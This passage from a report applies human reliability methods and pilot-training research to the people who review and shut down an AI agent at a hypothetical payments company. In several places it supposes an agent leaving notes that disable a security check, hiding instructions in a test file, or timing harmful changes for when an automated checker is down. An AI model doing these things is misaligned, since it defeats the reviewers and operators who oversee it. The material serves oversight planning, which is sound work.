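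### HEART and a worked AI shutdown

Human reliability methods start from a basic error rate for a type of task and adjust it for the circumstances. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and is one of the simplest. It has nine general types of task, each with a nominal error rate. The highest rate is 0.55 (plausible range 0.35 to 0.97), for a totally unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. The rate is 0.003 for moving a system into a new state by following a procedure, with some checking.

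The analyst then picks from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for shortage of time. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

error probability = nominal rate × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1],

with one bracket for each condition.

The operator at the payments company has to halt the agent by following a checklist, a task with a nominal error rate of 0.003. She has practised the shutdown but never needed it, so an analyst might apply half of the effect of unfamiliarity, which gives (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9. A batch of payments is due to leave soon, so the analyst also applies 0.4 of the effect of time pressure, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The estimated error probability is 0.003 × 9 × 5 = 0.135, or about one failure in seven or eight attempts.

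The two proportions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. An analyst who chose 0.3 and 0.2 would get 0.05, and one who chose 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.29. Applying both conditions in full gives 0.56, almost the same as HEART's rate for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, so the method is at least internally consistent. But adding another strong condition could push the result above 1, the maximum for a probability, and the analyst would have to cap it.

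Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against three decades of research. Of some 25,000 papers, only 180 met their standards, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error counts. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. Distraction can multiply the error probability by up to 4, and the time of day by up to 2.4, with the worst performance at around 3 a.m. If someone pages the payments operator at that hour and the full effect applies, her error probability rises from 0.135 to 0.32.

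Williams invented HEART, and his firm partly funded the review, so it is not an independent test. The evidence for some multipliers is also very thin. The one for unnecessary extra people in a team, for example, comes from three studies. Bell and Williams consider it well established that the conditions affect performance, but uncertain by how much. HEART is therefore more useful to an AI developer for finding which change would help most than for producing an exact error probability. In the example, giving the operator enough time would cut the error probability from 0.135 to 0.027, whereas removing all unfamiliarity would cut it to 0.015.

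### Separating diagnosis from action

SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, estimates separate error probabilities for diagnosis and action. The distinction matters because a checklist for halting the agent only helps an operator who realises that she should halt it. SPAR-H starts with error probabilities of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and multiplies each by eight factors, such as available time, stress and the quality of procedures.

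For the shutdown, little training (×3) and barely enough time (×10) give an error probability of 0.03, less than a quarter of the HEART estimate for much the same situation.

Working out why the agent leaves notes for itself looks far harder. With no procedure for the diagnosis (×50), little relevant experience (×10) and a highly complex problem (×5), the multipliers come to 2,500, and simple multiplication would give a "probability" of 25. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H keeps the answer below 1 with the correction

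error probability = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1],

where N is the starting rate and M is the product of the multipliers. The result is 0.96. The exact figure deserves little trust, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.96 is informative. The company can reasonably count on its operator to carry out a shutdown she has practised, but it should not count on a quick and correct diagnosis of something new. A plan that lets her halt the agent before she understands the fault makes use of that difference.

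The NRC's newer method divides the response more finely. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* considers failures in detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, under 20 kinds of influence. Three of these influences set the base rate for each failure: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 have weights, which the method adds up instead of multiplying:

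error probability = base rate × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor.

Weights of 2 and 3 raise the base rate by a factor of 4, whereas multiplying them would give 6. The recovery factor accounts for people catching their own mistakes, but the NRC sets it to 1 unless the analyst has a reason to change it. This caution seems justified, because in one simulator study that Xing and colleagues cite, crews recovered from only about a fifth of their 65 errors, and from one of 17 errors of understanding.

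IDHEAS-ECA also calculates the chance that people do everything right but too late, by comparing how long they need with how long they have. If the payments operator has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake and a 5 percent chance of running out of time, her total chance of failure is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. A drill that records only whether she completed the checklist would not show whether she finished in time.

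The lowest rates the method allows are 1 in 10,000 for detection and for action, and 1 in 1,000 for the other three functions. A response that needs all five functions would therefore fail about once in 300 attempts, even if well-trained people handled a familiar event in ideal conditions. A developer cannot use this method to justify assuming that human oversight of an unheard-of AI failure is more reliable than that.

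### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

If each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of faulty changes, multiplying the two rates gives 1 percent that get past both. This is correct only if the reviewers' misses are independent, and in practice they usually aren't. Besides sharing an automated check, both reviewers may face faults that are hard for anyone to see, and the second may relax because a colleague has already approved the change.

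THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an older nuclear method, deals with this by setting five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the second reviewer's error rate when working alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | If N = 0.1 | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
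| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer cuts missed faults by only a little under half. Hiring a better second reviewer would not help much, because the formula never gives a value below one half, even if N is zero. A third reviewer with the same high dependence would reduce the share of missed faults to about 3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all three worked independently. The company would gain more from giving the second reviewer different information, such as the log of what the agent did instead of the test results the first reviewer saw.

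Xing and colleagues describe an event that shows how dependence arises. In 1990, operators at the Catawba nuclear plant in the United States were raising the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and watching three gauges for the first sign of a rise. Maintenance work had left all three disconnected, and the system went over its pressure limit. Three gauges gave no more protection than one, because the same oversight had disabled them all.

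The five levels are a rough scale, and an analyst has to judge which one applies. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) still call dependence a critical source of uncertainty in human reliability analysis in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. Cheng and Mosleh (2025) note in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis* that dependence often comes from shared organisational or design causes, which researchers have explored too little. The NRC is still working on its own guidance and asked for public comments on it in its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

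The payments company can measure the dependence between its two reviewers by planting faults and having both check the same ones separately. Each reviewer might miss 20 of 200 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss 11, the second reviewer has missed 55 percent of the faults that got past the first, which matches high dependence. This test captures dependence caused by shared tools and difficult faults. To find out whether reviewers relax when they know that a colleague has already approved a change, the company would also have to run the test with the first reviewer's verdict visible to the second.

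### How accurate the estimates are

Gore and colleagues tested a simplified version of THERP, called ASEP, against the examination results. Experienced examiners used it to estimate error probabilities for 162 randomly chosen tasks and for all 45 that operators had failed. The estimates averaged about twice the observed failure rate. They were close for tasks rated easy under ASEP and much too high for those rated difficult. This is a respectable result for a method designed to be cautious. But the examiners were estimating how well operators carry out a task once someone has diagnosed the problem, which is the easiest part of a response to an AI failure to predict.

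The International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study was a harder test. Before seeing the results, teams of analysts using different methods predicted how crews would perform in simulated reactor accidents, including the feedwater scenario. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was clearly the best. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams used the same method and still disagreed substantially, so agreeing on a method would not be enough to make an estimate reliable.

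With so few crews, the results could not always show which analysts were right. For one action in the simpler version of a scenario with a burst steam generator tube, Xing and colleagues list bounds on the error probability of 0.3 and 18 percent, so predictions of 0.5 percent and 15 percent would both fit. Bell and Williams view the evidence more favorably. They cite a report from the international study among those that found HEART's quick assessments broadly in line with known data and as informative as those of more complicated methods. Both views can be right, since analysts may agree on which actions are hardest but disagree about the error probabilities.

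Expert judgement also affects methods that appear to be based only on data. Operators in simulator training missed 4 of 1,872 alarms, a rate of about 1 in 500. NRC staff divided that rate by five to ten to remove the effect of other difficulties, compared it with 11 similarly adjusted figures and chose 1 in 10,000 as the lowest error rate for detection. When studies had shown that a condition harms performance but had not measured errors, the staff gave it a weight of 1.1 or 1.2, as they did for many aspects of teamwork and organisation. A weight of 1.2 would barely change the estimated error rate for a problem like OpenAI's in May, when one team saw the agents' message board and the leaders responsible for incidents did not hear about it.

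The draft database includes a warning that analysts should verify its figures before using them. According to NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2025), the agency published the database in January 2025 and, in July, a handbook that includes a verification of it. The current figures may therefore differ from those in the draft.

The most serious objection is that the methods fit novel events badly. An analyst has to define the correct action before estimating how often people will fail to take it, but in a novel incident nobody knows the correct action in advance. Xing and colleagues also leave out errors of commission, in which people do something harmful rather than fail to do what they should. Knight Capital's team made this kind of error when it removed the working code from seven servers. The draft's table on familiarity has only two entries for events so rare that people have no plan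 or mental picture of them. One is the German task that went wrong once in three attempts, and the other is a rate of 0.5 for dispensing medicine with no policy or procedure for the situation.

### Attempts to apply the methods to AI oversight

Several papers from a July 2026 conference on nuclear risk discuss how human reliability analysis should deal with AI. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that automation bias in safety reviews is a problem of human and organisational reliability rather than a fault in the AI model. Stein also notes that a reviewer may take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem.

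In THERP's terms, such a reviewer is dependent on the checker. Suppose the payments company's automated checker misses 5 percent of faults and its reviewer misses 10 percent when she works alone. If the two were independent, 0.5 percent of faults would get past both. With high dependence, she would miss 55 percent of the faults the checker missed, so about 2.8 percent of all faults (0.05 × 0.55) would get past both. THERP's equations describe dependence between people, so applying them to a person and a machine is an extrapolation. It is still likely to be more accurate than multiplying the two rates, which assumes there is no automation bias.

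People who depend on a faulty aid can also do worse than people with no aid. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment on pilots flying in icy conditions. The pilots let the aircraft reach the shaking that precedes a stall in 8 percent of cases with an accurate display of the ice, 21 percent with no display, and 74 percent with an inaccurate one. A planner who assumes that reviewers make errors at their unaided rate when the checker is wrong could therefore be far too optimistic.

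Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, sets out a basis for analysing the safety of teams that combine people and AI, and asks which tasks should involve AI at all. This helps define the problem, but no method yet seems to include error probabilities measured on people who oversee AI agents.

Statistical work on new reactors suggests how much such measurements would help. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) examines how sparse data affect estimates for highly automated plants. The study used a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA and an invented dataset with the same kinds of gap as the real one, with the fewest entries for the harshest conditions. With reasonable data, the upper end of an estimate was about two to four times the lower end. For conditions with fewer than three entries, it could be five to ten times the lower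 end. The authors regard these ratios as preliminary orders of magnitude. The ratios cover only the uncertainty from sparse data, and disagreement between analysts would add to it.

### What exercises can prove

A company can also measure its own error rate, but showing that a rate is low takes many trials. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, so the company needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 1 percent. For other low rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

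| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Good teams will often fail such a test. A team with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The company should set the number of trials beforehand, because if it keeps adding trials until the results look good, it will eventually find support for almost any claim.

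A company can get 300 trials from reviewers in a year if ten of them each check 30 planted faults, although the result describes the group, not any one person. This is impractical for incident responders, because ten of them taking part in two exercises each per year would need 15 years. Twenty clean exercises in one year would show only that the error rate is probably below 14 percent.

The trials also have to resemble the real event. Running the same shutdown drill 300 times on weekday mornings reveals little about how an operator would respond when woken at night by an ambiguous alert. The calculation assumes that all trials have the same chance of failure and do not influence each other, but people learn from each exercise and tell their colleagues about it. Exercises can therefore almost never prove that an error rate is very low, although they can reveal a high one quickly, since three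 failures in the first five trials are enough to reject any claim of good performance.

### Starting from a pessimistic default

Since neither borrowed figures nor a few exercises can justify a low error probability, a planner can start with a high one and lower it only as results come in. For an untested response, a simple choice is to treat every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. Radziszewski and Sakurahara start from the same assumption for their lowest base rates. The 50 percent figure is not unreasonably pessimistic, since it is close to HEART's 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed and lower than the feedwater crews' failure rate.

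After some trials, the revised estimate is

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).

This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The same calculation gives an upper limit, with a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below it.

| Test results so far | Revised estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% |
| 5 trials, no failures | 14% | 39% |
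| 20 trials, no failures | 5% | 13% |
| 20 trials, 1 failure | 9% | 21% |
| 20 trials, 5 failures | 27% | 44% |
| 100 trials, no failures | 1% | 3% |

The planner should use the upper limit where a failure would do serious or irreversible harm, and can use the middle estimate where the company could repair the damage. A high initial assumption has little lasting effect, because 20 trials outweigh it.

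Each result should change only the estimate it is relevant to. Twenty successful shutdown drills are good evidence about shutdowns but almost no evidence about diagnosing a new kind of failure. To estimate diagnosis errors, the company would need to run exercises with incidents the responders have never seen, and the default should stay at 50 percent or more until it has done so. It should estimate reviewers' error rate separately by planting faults at a realistic rate, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. Radziszewski and Sakurahara constrain their model so that the error rate under harsher conditions can't be lower than the rate under milder ones. By the same rule, if responders misdiagnose 20 percent of familiar incidents in exercises, the planner should assume at least 20 percent for novel ones, even if there are few data on those.

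Estimates should also rise again when the evidence goes out of date. If the company replaces the agent or its control screen, the planner might count each earlier trial as half a trial. One failure in 20 would then count as half a failure in ten, and the estimate would rise from 9 to 12.5 percent. How much to discount is a matter of judgement, as it is for staff who have not practised for several months, but writing the rule down in advance at least prevents anyone from adjusting it to get the answer they want.

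A pessimistic default has its own drawbacks. Gore and colleagues found that cautious estimates were furthest from the truth for the tasks that looked hardest, so a planner could spend money protecting against errors that people seldom make. A manager might also conclude that people are too unreliable to be worth training. The default should prompt the company to test its staff, not replace the test.

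Sometimes no realistic amount of testing will let the company assume a low enough error probability. Suppose it expects to need an emergency shutdown four times a year. At the HEART estimate of 0.135, its operator would fail about once every two years. If the company can accept only one failure in 50 years, she must fail no more than once in 200 attempts, and it would take about 600 clean drills to show that. The company would do better to add a safeguard that automatically blocks unusual payments until someone approves them. If the safeguard fails one time in 50, the chance that both it and the operator fail is 0.135 × 0.02, or 0.0027, which is about one failure in 90 years. That holds only if the agent cannot disable the safeguard and the operator does not respond more slowly because she knows it is there.

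## Which training and exercises work: trials and programme records

The payments company could also lower its operator's error rate by training her better. It might have her repeat the same shutdown until she barely has to think about it, or surprise her with a different problem each time. Researchers have compared these two approaches by testing pilots in a flight simulator.

### Predictable and varied practice

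The Dutch group behind the surprise stall experiment ran the comparison in 2018 with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type they did not know well. When one engine fails in such an aircraft, the other pushes it to one side, and below a certain speed the controls can no longer hold it straight. Each pilot practised for about half an hour in 14 short runs, ten with an engine failure and four with a rudder failure.

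Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots then repeated the same kind of run several times. The researchers told the other ten only that something would go wrong. After their first attempt, these pilots learned what had failed and then tried a different version of it. For this group, the researchers also varied the wind, the side and timing of the failure, and the order of the different failures.

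All the pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. One engine slowly lost power, the other faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder became much less effective. The pilots had practised with each kind of fault, but never both at once. They also had to work out for themselves how to land, for example by keeping the speed high or descending steeply with little power.

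Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group made a loss of control worse by adding power. With so few pilots, the true success rate could be from about 55 to almost 100 percent after varied practice, and from about 3 to 56 percent after predictable practice. The size of the benefit is uncertain, although chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

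In the test, the pilots with varied practice named the faults no faster than the other group, but they handled the aircraft better. As they slowed to the critical speed, they had the working engine at 19 percent of full power on average, compared with 56 percent in the other group. They also rated the events as easier to understand. During practice they had taken longer to identify some of the faults, so a trainer who saw only the practice session might have concluded that the varied training was worse.

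Feedback forms would not have shown the difference either. The pilots rated their interest and enjoyment at 44.7 out of 49 after varied practice and 43.9 after predictable practice.

The researchers also gave the pilots an unrelated surprise, in which the displayed airspeed fell increasingly below the true speed. The groups averaged 118 and 136 seconds to identify the problem, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice apparently taught the pilots more about engines, rudders and speed but didn't make them much better at handling surprises in general.

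Novices may benefit from variety too. In *The Education of Attention as Explanation of Variability of Practice Effects*, Huet, Jacobs and colleagues had 20 people with no flying experience practise the last part of a landing 180 times in a simulator. In the first of their two experiments, those whose practice varied learned faster, apparently because they came to notice the most useful visual information.

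### When variety gets in the way

Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability* that too much variety in training can also cause problems. Their 76 volunteers played a video game in which they steered a spaceship while dismantling mines. A letter on the screen showed the type of mine, and each type needed its own sequence of key presses.

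All the volunteers practised the same three sequences equally often. One group learned them one at a time, a second practised all three together from the start, and a third began with one at a time and gradually mixed them.

When the mines later appeared in mixed order, the group that had learned one sequence at a time made more mistakes on the first key press. These volunteers knew how to carry out each sequence but had little practice choosing between them. The researchers then added a mine that needed a shortened version of a familiar sequence. This time, the group that had practised everything together made the most mistakes, significantly more than the group that had learned one sequence at a time.

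The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. The group that learned one sequence at a time had happened to practise the relevant sequence alongside a decoy mine that needed only the last key press, which helped prepare them for the new mine. Nearly everyone destroyed the new mine anyway. A week later, the groups no longer differed on any test. The researchers suspect that the first round of tests had given everyone some mixed practice, a problem in many retention studies.

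They suggest starting with repetition and adding variety later. The group that trained this way avoided both weaknesses but was not clearly the best on any test, so the advice is sensible but unproven. To follow it, the payments company would have a new operator repeat the shutdown until she can do it reliably, then mix in other situations. Some of these should require her to stop one job and leave the rest running, or to recognise that she need not stop anything. If every drill ended in a full shutdown, she would learn that an alert always means shutting everything down.

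### Teaching people to steady themselves

A second approach is to teach people what to do with the surprise itself. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a procedure with the initials COOL:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit up straight and relax the shoulders and hands.
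- Observe: read out the basic instruments and describe what the aircraft is doing, without trying to explain it yet.
- Outline: suggest what the problem might be.
- Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots heard the same briefing about startle and surprise and flew the same five training scenarios, but did not learn the procedure. All 24 then faced four new emergencies: wing flaps that extended on only one side, cargo that slid towards the tail on take-off, a false stall warning and a false airspeed reading. The researchers scored the pilots against a list of appropriate actions.

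| What the researchers scored | Average score with the procedure | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as climbing higher for safety | 60% | 34% |

The procedure improved the pilots' decisions but made their first reactions worse. After the cargo slid, the nose rose sharply, and the pilots had to push it down at once. Of the eight pilots in the COOL group who lost control of the pitch and whose voice recordings survived, five began reading out the instruments before they regained control. The researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. The pilots may have been unusually keen to use the procedure because they knew the researchers were testing it.

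The COOL group also made better decisions without diagnosing the faults any better. None of the 24 pilots realised that the cargo had moved, but more of those with the procedure took precautions that made sense whatever the cause, such as preparing for the landing early and at a safer height. A responder at the payments company could similarly keep the agent away from the payment system while she is still unsure why it leaves notes. The slower reaction would matter little if she has all afternoon, but it could matter a great deal to an operator who has 20 seconds to block a batch of payments, so the operator should block them before taking the deep breath.

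Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tried to avoid this drawback with a shorter procedure: aviate, breathe, check. They tested it on 25 airline pilots in the flap and cargo emergencies and found no significant effect on performance, stress or mental effort. After the cargo slid, two of 13 pilots with the procedure selected the full flap setting, which made the aircraft much harder to control, compared with five of 12 without it. In the flap emergency, the figures were six of 11 with the procedure and five of 12 without it. A trial this small could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

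The pilots nevertheless liked the shorter procedure, rating its usefulness at 7.0 out of 10 in the cargo emergency. Piras and colleagues put the earlier group's rating of COOL at 5.2, but those were different pilots in a separate trial that used a five-point scale. Piras (2022) also reports, in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, that pilots carried out the shorter procedure more often than COOL after sudden upsets. It therefore seems easier to use, but nobody has yet shown that it makes pilots safer.

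### Whether people use what they learned

A procedure can help only if people remember to use it. In the 2020 trial, pilots completed all four steps in about 90 percent of the emergencies. They had learned the procedure less than a day earlier, the researchers had asked them to use it whenever anything unusual happened, and a note attached to the controls listed the steps.

In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) tested a similar method during the regular refresher training of 38 airline pilots, who had only watched a video about it. Only seven used the method in a scenario that gave them the chance, and many rated it poorly suited to the scenario and to real flights.

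Records from real flights would be better evidence, but the closest substitute is a survey. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 pilots at a large European airline that had been teaching a "reset" method since 2017. The training included a briefing, a lightning strike in virtual reality and a three-and-a-half-hour simulator session. To reset, pilots first get the aircraft under control, then announce the reset, press back into the seat, breathe slowly, relax their muscles and check on their colleague.

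Of the 217 pilots who had been startled or surprised on a real flight, 85 (39 percent) had used the method. Those who had not used it cited the urge to act quickly as one reason. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe this as a "startle paradox", in which people find such a method hardest to apply when it would help most. Among the users, "check colleague" and "deep breaths" were the most popular steps, so some pilots had in effect shortened the method themselves.

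The pilots' opinions were much more favourable than this level of use suggests. Of the 217 pilots, 89 percent felt at least a little better prepared because of the method, and 71 of the 85 users called it moderately or very useful. But 9 to 14 percent of the users thought it had worsened such things as their decisions or awareness of the situation. Nobody measured how well the pilots flew, and only about 7 percent of the airline's pilots answered the survey. Those interested in the method were probably more likely to answer.

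*Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022) also reports opinions, from interviews with 50 US airline pilots. The pilots generally believed they and their colleagues handled unexpected events well. Yet most pilots in the stall experiment did worse when surprised, so testing pilots is better than relying on their confidence. The interviews are more useful for ideas about what to practise. Pilots said that when no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew or drew on a similar past event. They also described "winding the clock", or taking time to think before acting, and wanted more simulator training with surprises.

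### Short refreshers and planted faults

The pilots in these trials took the test soon after training, but the payments operator may go months before needing the training. Hospital staff face a similar gap with resuscitation, which many learn on a course and then seldom need. Certificates commonly last two years, but some hospitals now ask staff to practise on a manikin for a few minutes every few months.

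The retention studies suggest why short, regular refreshers could work. On Tatel's line for mostly medical and dental tasks, people keep 69 percent of their training gain after three months. If a short session fully restored the skill each time, someone who practised every three months would never fall much below that level. This is a projection from averages, so a hospital or a payments company would still need to test staff just before a refresher, when their skill is lowest.

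Reviewers can practise during their normal work. Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and afterwards notify the screener that the weapon was fake. Employers send staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that try to steal passwords. The payments company could plant faulty changes in its review queue in the same way.

Reviewers can raise their detection rate without becoming more skilled, simply by flagging more changes. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of planted faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound changes, and six months later she catches 90 percent but wrongly flags 5 percent. Her sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she tells faulty changes from sound ones, has risen only from 2.85 to 2.93, and she now raises 400 more false alarms in every 10,000 sound changes. The company may still welcome the change because she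 catches more faults. A company that counts only clicks on its simulated phishing emails also misses false alarms, because staff who report every unfamiliar message will score perfectly.

People may also learn the examples instead of the type of fault, much as Becker's students improved most on the letter they had seen more often. The payments company could check for this by keeping one type of fault out of the training. Reviewers might practise on notes telling a later session to skip a check, and then be tested on an instruction that the agent has hidden in a test file. If they catch 90 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second, they have mostly learned to recognise suspicious notes. An employer can run the same check for phishing by testing staff with a type of message it has never sent them.

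### Rehearsing the whole response

Planted faults only give reviewers practice up to the point of raising the alarm. Software companies practise the rest of the response by deliberately breaking parts of their own systems, which is called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix made this well known with a program that switches off its servers at random. The program mainly tests whether the software can cope, but when it can't, the on-call staff have a real fault to investigate. Some companies also rehearse past incidents in conversation. A trainer plays the failing system and says what the screens show, while a new member of staff decides what to check next.

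In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident without touching any system. In 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, held tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with staff from government and industry. These exercises are cheap and can include lawyers and senior managers, who would not join a shutdown drill. But participants can say "we would revoke its passwords" without checking whether anyone on duty knows how. Participants' reports of feeling better prepared are opinions, like those in the airline survey. A company can measure results by timing a real shutdown before and after the exercise, or by counting how many of the gaps the exercise revealed are closed three months later.

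The payments company could use any of these methods to prepare its team to contain the agent. The ratings in the table are based on what people have to do in each exercise, because none of the trials described here compared the methods directly.

| Exercise | Stopping procedure | Diagnosis | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shutdown drill | Good practice | None | None |
| Planted faults in the review queue | None | Practice at noticing, little at explaining | Little |
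| Faults injected into a copy of the live system | Good practice | Good practice for faults the trainers can imitate | Some, if staff must decide for themselves |
| Tabletop exercise | Reveals missing steps but gives no practice | Some, in discussion | Good practice if the real decision-makers attend |
| Unannounced drill with a realistic, ambiguous alert | Good practice | Some | Good practice |

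To teach the procedure, the company would do best to start with the plain shutdown drill. The operator should use a test copy of the system to practise stopping real sessions, cancelling the scheduled jobs that would otherwise start overnight, and withdrawing real passwords. She can repeat this until it is routine, while the company records her errors and time.

Injected faults are the most useful for practising diagnosis because the same symptom can have several causes. In one exercise the agent writes the note that switches off the security check, in the next an outsider plants it, and in a third an employee does. The responders see similar logs at first and have to find the evidence that distinguishes the three cases. Trainers can let them explore the system with some guidance instead of showing them the answer. In a simulator experiment on autopilot failures, people trained through guided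 exploration diagnosed more failures correctly than those trained in other ways.

Operators need a different exercise to practise using their authority, because a person can know how to stop an agent, see good reason to do it, and still hesitate. A drill on the shutdown commands would not have changed the advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June. In a more useful exercise, the company would page the operator at night with an unclear alert, tell her that stopping the agent will delay customers' payments, and see whether she stops it or starts calling managers. If she calls three people in turn and each takes ten minutes to reply, she will not act for half an hour. The company can then give her written permission to stop the agent on her own judgement. It also has to support her when she stops an agent unnecessarily, or she will hesitate next time.

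### Whether anyone can rehearse a novel incident

Trainers can vary the wind, the engine or the source of a suspicious note, but nobody can practise for an incident that no one has imagined. The unrelated airspeed test supports this objection, because half an hour of varied practice with engines and rudders gave the pilots no clear advantage when their instruments misled them.

But most of a new incident may still be familiar. The pilots in the 2018 test had never faced a failing engine and a weak rudder together, and those with varied practice coped because they understood how power and speed affect the aircraft. An agent might do something new while using ordinary passwords, scheduled jobs and configuration files. Responders who have practised with these in many combinations should at least know where to look and what they can safely switch off. The evidence comes from one short experiment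 with an immediate test, so it is unknown how long the advantage would last.

Varied practice is less likely to help when the new element is the agent's purpose. Understanding how an engine pulls an aircraft sideways helps in every engine failure because the physics stays the same. An AI agent's behaviour is not fixed in this way, and a new version may respond differently to the same instruction. Responders who have practised on 20 incidents with one agent could even become too confident about the next agent.

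The COOL trial suggests a more modest goal for that situation, which is to make safe decisions without finding the cause. The pilots never discovered that the cargo had moved, but those who stopped to observe the whole situation still chose safer ways to land. The company can run a similar exercise with no discoverable cause and judge the team only on whether it limited what the agent could reach, kept the logs, and reversed its choices when new facts came in. Someone outside the team should write the scenario, because responders who helped to write it will not be surprised.

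## How much practice to keep: models and existing rules

Exercises take the payments company's staff away from their ordinary work, so someone has to decide how much practice they should get. Economists have begun to treat practice as an investment, in which a company spends money on skill now so that its staff can cope when the automation fails. Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines instead set practice floors, the minimum recent practice a person needs to keep a role.

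### How a better checker can weaken the reviewers

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker that is unavailable 20 percent of the time. Evidence that anyone could see, the reviewers' skill and the checker all help to detect errors. The model measures each contribution in d′ squared, where d′ is how well someone tells faulty work from sound, because contributions from independent sources add up in those units. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work. Its reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill each period, and it chooses the practice and training that minimise its total costs, including the expected harm from missed errors.

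A better checker makes skill less valuable while the checker is working. For reviewers with 0.48 units of skill, one more unit would raise detection from 53 to 64 percent with the weakest checker in the model, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent with the strongest. When the checker is down, the same unit would raise detection from 21 to 37 percent, but the organisation expects that to happen only a fifth of the time.

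The table compares three organisations that have each had a working checker for a long time before it fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept | Detection with checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

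These results come from a simulation with invented parameters. They show how a good checker could leave a company badly exposed, but they do not estimate how exposed a real company would be. The recovery in the last column is probably optimistic, because new training in the simulation starts to help in the next period.

The model also assumes that the organisation knows which kind of error it is looking for and notices at once that the checker has failed. In the model, reviewers never defer to the checker, and their mistakes are independent of the checker's. If skilled reviewers benefited more from a good checker than unskilled ones did, a better checker could make skill more valuable. Cheap training that fully replaced the lost practice would also prevent the decline.

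In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors overall. Averaged over working periods and outages, it misses 8.8 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. This assumes that errors are equally common at all times, but a faulty software update might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same moment. If errors were three times as common during outages and neither organisation adjusted its training, the one with the strongest checker would miss slightly more errors in total.

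The timing matters even more if an AI agent is trying to get a harmful change approved. An agent that could tell when the checker had failed would act then, when reviewers who have long relied on the strongest checker miss 78.5 percent of errors. Gan and Gan therefore distinguish minimising average harm from meeting a minimum standard at all times. Requiring the organisation with the strongest checker to detect at least half of errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15 percent, but it would still spend a third less than the organisation with the middle checker. Such a standard protects against bad timing, but an agent could still make a kind of error that nobody had specified.

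### How large a reserve to hold

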